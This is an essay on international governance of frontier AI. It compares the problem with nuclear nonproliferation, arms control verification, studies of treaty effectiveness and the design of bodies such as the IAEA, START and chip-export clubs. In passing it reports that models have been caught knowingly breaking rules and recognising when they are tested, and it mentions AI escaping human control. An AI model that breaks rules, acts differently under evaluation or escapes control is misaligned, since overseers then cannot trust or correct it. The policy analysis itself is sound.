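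In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow asked whether the agency's own aid had the same effect. They counted its projects in each country from 1972 to 2000 and singled out those related to producing and using reactor fuel, such as uranium prospecting and reactor design. They then estimated the chance that a state had an active weapons programme the following year, allowing for its rivals, disputes, alliances and economic strength.

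An average state had 0.7 of these fuel projects at a time. Raising that to 4.1 increased the predicted chance of a weapons programme from 0.14% to 0.75%, but for a country in Iran's position in 2000, a similar increase added 12 percentage points. Once Brown and Kaplow accounted for the agency's projects, aid between governments no longer had a significant effect. This contradicts Fuhrmann's finding, although his data began two decades earlier than theirs.

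It is again hard to tell whether aid leads to weapons programmes, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help finding uranium. Brown and Kaplow found that fuel projects tended to come before the start of weapons programmes, even by three years, which suggests that aid was partly responsible. But the three-year result was statistically weak, and a government can plan a weapons programme for years before outsiders notice. The sums were also small, with the agency spending about $6.6 million on fuel projects in 2010, less than 6% of its project budget.

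Small projects can still matter if they supply something a weapons programme lacks. A former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that the agency had helped develop. Oversight was also poor. The American government flagged 1,565 agency projects as possible risks between 1998 and 2006, and only 3% came with any description beyond a title.

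In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepted that civilian nuclear programmes give a state more technical ability but found that their link to weapons was overstated. An open energy programme draws foreign attention, so others are more likely to notice a weapons programme alongside it. It also makes the state more dependent on foreign suppliers and therefore more vulnerable to sanctions.

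These findings can all be partly true. Aid probably helped a few determined states while giving many others a reason to join and something to lose. Nobody has measured the net effect of the whole bargain.

Some proposals for AI contain a similar bargain. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny chips to states that do not join. The nuclear evidence suggests that suppliers should share the services of finished models before the means to build them, because they can cut off a service later but cannot take back engineering knowledge.

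### An "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, and the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a similar body for AI. Proposals differ, but according to Wasil, the new agency would usually set safety standards, check that developers meet them and spread the benefits of AI. Some supporters also want it to track advanced chips the way the IAEA tracks uranium.

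For her review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found 43. Some treat nuclear institutions as a template to copy, while others use them as a warning or as a source of concepts about rivalry and control. She argues that the big differences between AI and nuclear technology undermine only their use as a template, since a warning or a concept can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Her method probably favours the comparison somewhat, because she included only works that made recommendations from nuclear cases, and people who think the comparison worthless have little reason to write such works.

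Afina and Lewis make two main objections to using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a template for AI. The first is that a bomb needs rare materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is software that anyone can copy, and open-source AI is even harder to contain. The second is that fear of nuclear war drove states to create the agency, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They would prefer something closer to a drug regulator, with an international scientific panel alongside it.

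The objection about evidence has weakened since June 2023, as researchers have caught models knowingly breaking rules and recognising when they are being tested. The objection also relies on a simplified history of nuclear weapons. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Many of those involved thought they could not prevent it, and creating the agency still took 12 years. States eventually adopted the tools they could agree on, which were not the most reliable ones available.

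Software is the harder problem, though supporters reply that frontier AI needs chips, which inspectors can count. An inventory would detect stolen or undeclared chips but would not show what the declared ones had computed. Nuclear accounting works because diverting material leaves a shortfall that inspectors can find, but a chip used for a month of forbidden training is still in its rack when the inspector arrives. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, acknowledge that chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

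Delay would also do more harm. If the world's AI compute kept doubling every seven months, there would be about 35 times as much of it by the time an agency was set up, even if that took only three years from the start of talks.

Krawec borrows only the IAEA's method of evaluating states and leaves aside whether to build such an agency. She assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could have an AI equivalent, how hard that equivalent would be to build technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be ready. She works out three in detail.

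| The agency's tool | A version for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research papers and other public sources, refreshed twice a day | A public database of model releases, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium: companies have to be willing |
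| An itemised list of nuclear material at each facility | A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low: an authority would need the power to demand it |

The easiest tools would also constrain a determined cheater least. Public sources did not expose Iraq's programme, and a company or government with something to hide would leave it out of a voluntary report. Still, Krawec's first proposal could start at once, and Epoch AI's work on Chinese data centres already does part of it. Later inspectors could also check declarations against a record of who has which chips.

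Wasil is more sympathetic than Afina and Lewis. He thinks inspectors provide information that governments cannot easily get otherwise, but warns that enforcement depends on the great powers. His main example is the American withdrawal from the Iran deal. He also describes how Russia protected Syria in the Security Council after inspectors found that Syria had broken the ban on chemical weapons. He does not expect compliance to last forever, and sees an agreement on advanced AI as a way to gain perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years for safety research.

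The warning is more serious for AI than Wasil's examples suggest. Iran and Syria are middling powers, and great powers were divided over what to do about them. An agency that restrained frontier AI would mainly have to inspect the United States and China, both of which can veto any Security Council penalty. The agency could tell each government whether the other was cheating, but each would have to decide for itself how to respond.

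The nuclear concept that has transferred best to AI is control of a scarce input, which several works in Hatz's review apply to chips instead of uranium. Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt the treaty itself in a proposal they call "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits. Critics object that such a club would entrench the division between states with the technology and those without it, which is also the oldest complaint about the NPT.

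Such a club might suit the United States and China, since both would be members. Like the NPT, it would show that two rivals can agree to keep a dangerous technology from everyone else, which is much easier than agreeing to limit their own. The United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate limits on their own arsenals in separate treaties, so the NPT's record can't show how often rivals agree to such limits.

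## Estimating how often rivals agree and how often treaties work

The details of a single case can make a treaty look either promising or hopeless, so an adviser should first estimate its chances from how often rivals have agreed to limit their own weapons and how often such limits have worked. The adviser can then raise or lower that estimate to account for what is special about AI.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or about seven per decade worldwide, which makes them slightly more frequent than wars between states. Estimating how likely any two rivals are to agree would also require a count of the times they could have agreed and did not. But military spending suggests that rivals miss most of their opportunities. It came to $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*,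 point out that states arm largely without agreed limits.

### How monitoring can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals struggle to agree on arms control because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see how to attack the country or outbuild it. They find the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete because a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

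In their model, state A watches state B, which could arm in secret. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A rewards it with a better share of whatever they dispute. If A catches B arming, the deal ends in war or an arms race. B will not cheat in secret if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right side is what B expects to gain from one period of secret arming. B spends *k* on the effort, which succeeds with probability *λ*. *G* is how much better off B would be armed than caught, and *δ* is the weight B gives to the next period. The left side is what B expects to lose. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is the most A can offer as a reward. B forfeits that reward if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if A detects the attempt first, which happens with probability *τ*.

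Suppose the stake is worth 1 a year, avoiding conflict saves 2, and B would be 6 better off armed than caught. Let *k* be 0.1 and *δ* be 0.9. If a year of secret work has a 20% chance of success, A must be able to detect a failed attempt at least 43% of the time. If the chance of success is 30%, that minimum rises to 78%.

Spies and satellites can sometimes do this alone. If they can't, B has to admit inspectors. What they learn may make conflict so attractive to A that A would rather fight than keep the deal, and B will refuse inspectors if it foresees this. In the 20% example, suppose conflict is worth 6 to A and 2 to B before any inspection. The deal can survive only if inspections leave conflict worth no more than about 6.9 to A. A deal therefore exists when B can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

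Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They find that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however large the gain from cheating. If A can see everything, it learns of any arming at once and can respond as well as it could have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing.

This result leaves more hope for cooperation on superintelligence than the argument that a large enough prize rules it out. But the model assumes that B can make only modest progress before A can react. A sudden leap in AI capability would break that assumption, and so would cheating that no inspector could detect.

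### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The United States was encouraging plots against him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning about his security. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

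Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no Iraq war in 2003. The evidence does not establish this, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have invaded anyway.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and conscription let a country expand its army fast. Inspectors had managed to check such forces in defeated Germany, but Britain would not admit them. Its military stocks were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that if France learned this, it would stop believing Britain's guarantee against a German attack. This case fits the model only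 loosely, because Britain partly feared losing an ally's confidence.

The trade-off eased in one Cold War case. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could escape satellites. American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. The United States then proposed opening only one missile factory on each side. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

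Soviet leaders had by then concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. An agreement followed once both sides thought inspections were safe, which supports the theory. But the case also suggests a problem with the evidence, because Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said about it, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always claim to fear spies.

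The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off arose in important cases. The figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspection methods would have prevented.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate military technologies on two scales. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need more access. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

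Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies used as weapons or to carry them. Some changed position over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range missiles after 1970 and early satellites. Rivals reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Many agreements, usually with no inspectors or restricted ones. |
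| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases. Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with major verification problems. |

These counts overstate how common agreement is, because a technology counts as a success if some group of states ever limited it. The pattern across the four cells is more useful.

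The best evidence for the theory comes from the late 1970s, when the same two rivals were negotiating over two technologies at once. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled. Poor relations can't explain why only one negotiation succeeded. The Soviets wanted the anti-satellite ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Two more attempts failed in the 1980s. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites.

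Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the worst cell, the "dead zone", though it was not one of their cases. The placement looks right by their criteria. Military and civilian models run on the same chips, developers train them in much the same way, and an army can adopt a commercial model within days. The United States used Claude in operations in Iran, for example. AI is also spreading through armed forces and companies, so an inspector studying one model might learn about many other systems.

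Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. They reasoned that states gain little from limiting these, so the absence of treaties doesn't show how hard one would be to reach. AI in general is more like electricity than a drone. The failures in the dead zone are therefore better evidence about AI-guided drones and cyber weapons than about frontier AI as a whole.

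A more important problem is that the placement depends on what a treaty would limit. If it capped everyone's largest training runs, inspectors would have to find very large data centres, which satellites can help with, but would not have to tell military models from civilian ones. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so training them is closer to the nuclear industry than to software in general.

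Such a cap on training would deny medicine and industry whatever larger models could have done for them. Coe and Vaynman observe a similar tradeoff for the interwar powers, which could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but only by giving up the vehicles' economic value. Inspections could also expose some of the AI industry's most valuable secrets. Inspectors could probably count chips without learning much, but they would learn far more by checking what the chips compute.

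Frontier AI therefore seems to fall on the border between the nuclear cell and the dead zone, but it may not stay there. Other technologies have shifted, as when long-range rockets became easier to limit around 1970 and satellites became harder to limit. If developers learn to train dangerous models with much less compute, training will spread to more and smaller sites, and the case for placing AI in the dead zone will strengthen.

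For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. A ban on certain cyberattacks, for example, requires no inspection of anyone's software. But with limits on behaviour, states can respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for most cyberattacks but not for a system that escapes human control.

### What the studies of treaties found

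In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest test of whether treaties work. They reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. A few treaties seemed to do harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman single out the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face little penalty for breaking them. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*,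 reports that the Fourth Geneva Convention, on protecting civilians in war, was also associated with worse outcomes.

These associations have the same weakness as the studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because governments choose whether to join. The lack of a measurable effect can also mean there were too few good studies to detect one.

Hoffman and his colleagues also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one that seemed to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not seem to help. This has become the study's best-known lesson, but there is little evidence for it in security. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties and two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms. The other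 28, which included every security treaty in the review, had none. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore depends on two environmental treaties out of 33.

The review's evidence on security is limited in another way. Its 28 remaining treaties cover human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues as well as security, whereas Vaynman's 225 agreements all concern arms control. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, such as SALT II and the INF Treaty, which are among the closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China.

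The result on transparency seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman's argument that monitoring is essential. The difference is probably due to whom a violation harms. A government that learns of torture abroad usually has little reason of its own to retaliate, while one that learns of a rival's secret missiles can build more missiles itself. Information is more useful in arms control because the victim of cheating is also the enforcer. An AI treaty between two rivals would have this advantage, as long as the victim still had time to respond.

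### Whether states only sign what they would have done anyway

High compliance with a treaty can be misleading too. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. If a state plans to build 1,000 missiles and signs a limit of 1,000, it will comply perfectly and the treaty will have achieved nothing. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties and inferred that enforcement matters little.

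They defined a treaty's depth as the distance between what it requires and what a state would otherwise do. A deeper treaty offers larger benefits but also a larger reward for cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. Coe and Vaynman's model similarly implies that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a state that already faces 100.

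The first superpower limits on offensive missiles fit this criticism fairly well. SALT I, signed in 1972, roughly froze the number of missile launchers at what each side had or was already building. It did not limit warheads, and both sides went on to put several on each missile.

Other agreements don't fit this explanation well. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up a battleship that was three-quarters finished. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Soviet Union was short of money and might have retired some of its missiles anyway, but it's hard to believe it would have scrapped an entire class of modern missiles without a treaty.

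Soviet cheating is also evidence that the treaties prohibited things the Soviet Union wanted to do. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) recall that the Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. It also violated SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data.

Arms control continued despite these violations. The superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) while earlier violations were still unresolved. Egel and Vaynman argue that a flawed agreement can still be worth keeping for the information it provides. The United States used Open Skies Treaty flights to respond to Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, although it had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010. Their argument is weaker where a single violation could be decisive, since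 an illegal superintelligence might threaten American survival in a way that one illegal radar did not.

The depth of an AI treaty could also change quickly. Suppose two governments cap training runs at four times the size of today's largest. The cap would not constrain them at first, so they might agree to it easily. But if training runs grew as fast as the world's computing capacity, which doubles every seven months, developers would reach the cap after 14 months. The temptation to cheat would appear then, and the treaty would depend on a monitoring system designed for a cap that was easy to obey.

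### What changed before rivals agreed

The main agreements between naval powers and between the nuclear superpowers each followed some change that made a deal easier or more attractive.

| Agreement | What changed beforehand | Main means of checking | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | The First World War ended, and legislators resisted paying for a naval race | Spies and newspapers | 1923–1936 |
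| **ABM Treaty** | Satellites improved, and the Soviet Union approached nuclear parity | Satellites | 1972–2002 |
| **INF Treaty** | Soviet leaders became less worried about secrecy, and negotiators designed narrower inspections | Inspectors | 1988–2019 |
| **START** | The INF Treaty had shown that both sides could accept inspectors | Satellites and inspectors | 1994–2009 |
| **New START** | START expired, and its inspections stopped | Satellites and inspectors | 2011–2026 |

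The five treaties lasted between 13 and 31 years, longer than the 10 years that Wasil hopes an AI agreement could gain for safety research. Only the ABM and INF treaties lasted about 30 years, and none came close to 50, his most hopeful figure.

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT I eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from similar pads, so an observer could not easily tell the two programmes apart. By 1971 it kept its missiles in hardened silos and used larger, liquid-fuelled rockets for space, so American intelligence could distinguish them. Because both changes happened in the same few years, we can't tell from this case whether either would have been enough alone. For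 AI, the case suggests investing both in better sensors and in data centres designed so that their purpose is easier to see.

Rivals do not seem to need good relations to reach an agreement. Egel and Vaynman note that SALT I came during a thaw, while negotiators worked on the INF Treaty at a time of high tension. They also question whether the two sides have to be equal, and urge the United States to explore deals with unequal terms. Japan's acceptance of a smaller navy in 1922 supports their view, although Japan later abandoned the naval treaties. Vaynman and Volpe think China may refuse nuclear arms control until it catches up with the United States. If China takes the same view of AI, its small share of the world's compute could delay an agreement even if its models are nearly as good as American ones.

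Domestic politics may matter more than relations between the rivals. Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible because they make a rival's future behaviour less certain. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while states that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive monitoring. One of her main cases is the INF Treaty, which followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The United States and China mostly expect deception from each other, so her theory would predict intensive monitoring if a change of leadership in either country led to a treaty on AI. The theory gives advisers a reason to prepare a draft in advance, though it doesn't help much in predicting when one will be needed.

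New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, which left no treaty limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) gives two reasons why the great powers showed little interest in replacing such agreements. Their leaders do not feel the danger of failing to agree as their predecessors did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Each government also fears that if it appears eager for a deal, its rival will demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine.

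Weisiger thinks a nuclear crisis is the most obvious thing that could revive negotiations, but he doubts that it would reliably do so. It might instead convince a government that threats work. Similarly, a serious AI accident might frighten both governments into talks, or it might persuade each that it must not fall behind.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit strategic weapons in 1972, ten years after the Cuban missile crisis and 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Judging by this record, the United States and China are unlikely to agree to limit frontier AI within the next few years. The best reason to raise that estimate would be a way to check compliance that exposes few secrets, since advances of that kind preceded both the 1972 and 1987 agreements.

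## Choosing the form of an international institution for AI

Agreements between rivals have taken very different forms. The naval powers of 1922 set up no organisation to run their treaty, New START had a commission with two members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 178 member states. An adviser has to decide which of these, if any, an agreement on AI should resemble.

### Matching the form to the problem

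Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that institutions differ in form because states design them to serve their own interests, and the best design depends on the problem that brings the states together. They compared institutions by who may join, how many issues they cover, how much a central body does, how members share control and how easily members can change the rules. They made 16 conjectures about which problem leads to which design. The table applies these conjectures to AI.

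| Problem | How it arises in AI | Design that should help |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty about the world** | Nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be | A central body that pools research, vetoes for members, and terms they can revise |
| **Uncertainty about behaviour** | Neither rival can see what the other's chips are computing | A central body that collects and shares information |
| **Uncertainty about motives** | Neither knows whether the other would settle for parity | Costly conditions for joining, which put off states that mean to cheat |
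| **Distribution** | A limit can favour the leader or the follower | More members, more issues and terms they can revise |
| **Enforcement** | A state may gain by racing alone | Fewer members, more issues and a stronger central body |
| **Numbers** | Two states lead, but AI affects every state | A central body that covers more issues, extra votes for the states that matter most, fewer vetoes and fewer revisions |

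A distribution problem arises when several deals would each be better than no deal, but the parties disagree about which to choose. Cutting compute by the same percentage in both countries would keep the American lead over China at about seven to one, while capping both at China's present level would require the United States to give up about 86% of its compute. Both governments might prefer a compromise between these two deals to a race, but still fail to agree on the terms.

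Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by how much a state must value the future before complying is in its interest. Suppose each state gets 4 a year if all show restraint, 2 if all race, and 5 if it races alone, and any cheating ends the agreement for good. A state will then comply if it values next year at least a third as much as this year. If racing alone is worth 20 instead, it must value next year at least 89% as much as this year, and few governments facing an election or a crisis are that patient.

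AI raises problems of both cheating and relative gains, which call for opposite membership rules. A small group can punish cheating more easily, but a large one eases fears about relative gains, as Snidal argued. Koremenos and her co-authors suggest resolving this conflict by keeping the group small and adding issues to the bargain. The United States and China have already made one such trade, exchanging Nvidia chips for critical materials, according to the American commerce secretary. But when issues are linked, a dispute over one can bring down the agreement on all the others.

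These conjectures describe what self-interested states tend to choose, which is not always what works. They also do not cover crises in which the immediate gain from cheating outweighs all later consequences, which would include a secret attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Panels and standard-setters

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The least demanding is a scientific panel, which tries to establish the facts and leaves the response to governments. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research without recommending policies.

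An AI panel would reduce uncertainty about the world, which could also make cheating less attractive. With the payoffs above, where racing alone is worth 5, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt once both governments think the risk that a race ends in disaster is above 20%. A panel that moved both estimates from 10% to 25% would therefore make inspectors' job easier. But it would need evidence that both governments believed. Critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite point out that nearly two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data.

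Governments can also cripple a panel by restricting its mandate. France and Canada first planned the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, as an IPCC for AI. Backovsky and Bryson recount in *Going Nuclear?* that the first Trump administration insisted on a clause barring the partnership from developing high-level norms or policy. For at least three years, they write, its steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not study AI governance at all. Bryson was one of those experts, so the account is first-hand but not neutral.

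A standard-setting body, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization for airlines, agrees on rules that each government applies to its own companies. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an AI version that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would oversee developers, the international body would check whether each country met its standards, and members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed. Companies would risk fewer secrets because fewer foreigners would enter their laboratories. An international convention against bribing foreign officials has a similar structure. National courts punish companies, and outside inspectors check that governments are policing them.

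Such a body could work well for governments that want to regulate their companies but fear losing business to laxer countries. It would do much less to restrain a government that was itself racing to develop AI, since the national regulator would answer to that government. The threat of trade barriers is also weaker against the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries and plenty of ways to retaliate.

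### A joint laboratory

Governments could also develop AI together, or at least jointly study its safety. The standard precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the most ambitious proposal, Andrea Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility and ban everyone else from training models above a set amount of compute. This would end the race to develop advanced AI because the consortium would have no competitors. But the proposal resembles the 1946 plan for atomic energy, and countries would again have to agree on who gives up what first. Daniel Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly, admitted that it might be politically impossible.

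Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed a laboratory that would do only safety research, with access to companies' models. Such a laboratory is easier to imagine, but Ho's group warned that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them and could leak the models it studied. Critics also doubt that a large central project suits AI safety, because the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while researchers disagree about what making AI safe would involve.

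ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that rivals can share a laboratory. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the European Union has 45% of the votes, each other member has about 10%, and many decisions must be unanimous. According to the same overview, the United States could have built a satellite communications system alone but gave up some control to an international body, Intelsat, for the sake of its image. These precedents give some reason to hope that rivals could cooperate on small AI safety projects. They are less relevant to a shared frontier AI laboratory, because no government expected fusion research or telephone satellites to decide who would dominate the others.

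### Inspectorates, clubs and two-power agreements

An inspectorate gives each party evidence about what the others are doing. An "IAEA for AI" faces technical objections and would also take time to build. The IAEA took four years to adopt its first safeguards document and 40 to gain wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI inspectorate would probably have to start with narrow duties that the parties had already tested.

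A club rewards its members with something it can withhold from outsiders. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would withhold chips, and "NPT+" would withhold advanced AI itself from all but a limited number of states. The closest real example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, backed by the nuclear suppliers' export controls. One advantage of a club over a plain treaty is that members can punish a cheater by cutting off its supply, without needing a court or army.

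The strength of that threat depends on who makes the chips. A club that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could keep most countries from building frontier AI. It would have less power over China, which already gets about a third of its compute from domestic chips, by ChinaTalk's estimate. If China stayed outside, the club would be an alliance against it. If China joined, the two leading powers could use the club to restrain everyone else, but they would still need another way to restrain each other.

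A two-power agreement addresses that rivalry directly. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases, and a commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts from both countries settled disputes privately and by consensus. This form best fits a serious enforcement problem, since each side has only one partner to watch and punish. It also depends the most on relations between the two powers. New START's commission stopped meeting after October 2021, and when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

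### How existing bodies share votes and seats

Every form except a two-power agreement has to divide control between strong and weak states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines how five security arrangements do this: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary scheme for coordinating exports of arms and dual-use technology.

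| Arrangement | Who decides | Advantage for strong states | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA** | A 35-member board | 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology | Yes |
| **OPCW** | A 41-member council, usually by a two-thirds majority | Each region reserves seats for its most advanced chemical industries | Yes, even at short notice |
| **START treaties** | Two governments, by consensus | None, as the two are equal | Each side sends its own |
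| **Wassenaar Arrangement** | All members, by consensus | None | No |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | All members, at conferences every five years | None | No |

The IAEA gives its strong members influence without letting any one of them control its decisions. Its board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22 members, with a balance between regions. Choosing a director general takes two-thirds of the board, or 24 votes, so the 13 advanced states can block a candidate if they vote together but cannot appoint one on their own. An AI agency could reserve seats for the leading AI states in the same way, but two states hold most of the capability, and each would probably expect more than one vote out of 35.

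Making decisions by consensus protects every member, but it also lets any one member block them. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has impeded updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists of controlled goods since invading Ukraine. The other members cannot remove Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Some governments have introduced export controls outside the arrangement instead. To avoid this problem, a chip club would need a way to expel members and to update its lists by majority vote.

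The chemical weapons rules reverse the usual veto. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and the accused state cannot refuse. The council can stop the inspection only if a three-quarters majority, 31 of its 41 members, votes against it within 12 hours. This is the strongest inspection power in any of the five cases, but no state used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments seem to have feared that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them or prompt one in return. Members of an AI agreement with the same rule could also be too cautious to use it.

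The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 members, a support office of three people and no inspectors. It came into force in 1975 and relies on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991, and other governments learned its scale only from defectors. Members later worked on a system of checks, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that it did so because the checks would expose companies' proprietary information and because a cheater could still hide its work in legitimate facilities that it had no duty to declare.

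The two reasons are compatible. A country can hide a biological weapons programme in an ordinary laboratory and grow a stockpile from a tiny sample, so inspectors would have to see much legitimate work and might still miss the illegal work. A chemical arsenal requires large quantities of particular substances, and many states had declared stockpiles that inspectors could watch them destroy. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections of chemical plants could reveal enough about compliance without revealing too much about everything else.

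Training a frontier model takes a large site full of specialised hardware, a little like a chemical plant, but a finished model is as easy to copy and conceal as a vial of bacteria. An inspectorate is therefore more promising for overseeing training than for overseeing the use of existing models.

### What exists in late 2026

Several international bodies now deal with AI, but none of them can inspect a data centre or limit what a country builds.

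| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| **United Nations scientific panel** | 40 experts | Assess evidence and report each year |
| **United Nations global dialogue** | All UN members | Discuss policy |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 38 founding states, including China and Russia | Harmonise standards and help members to use AI, once it is running |
| **AI summits** | States that the host invites | Issue voluntary declarations |
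| **Network of national AI institutes** | Ten founding members, including the United States but not China | Test models together and compare methods |

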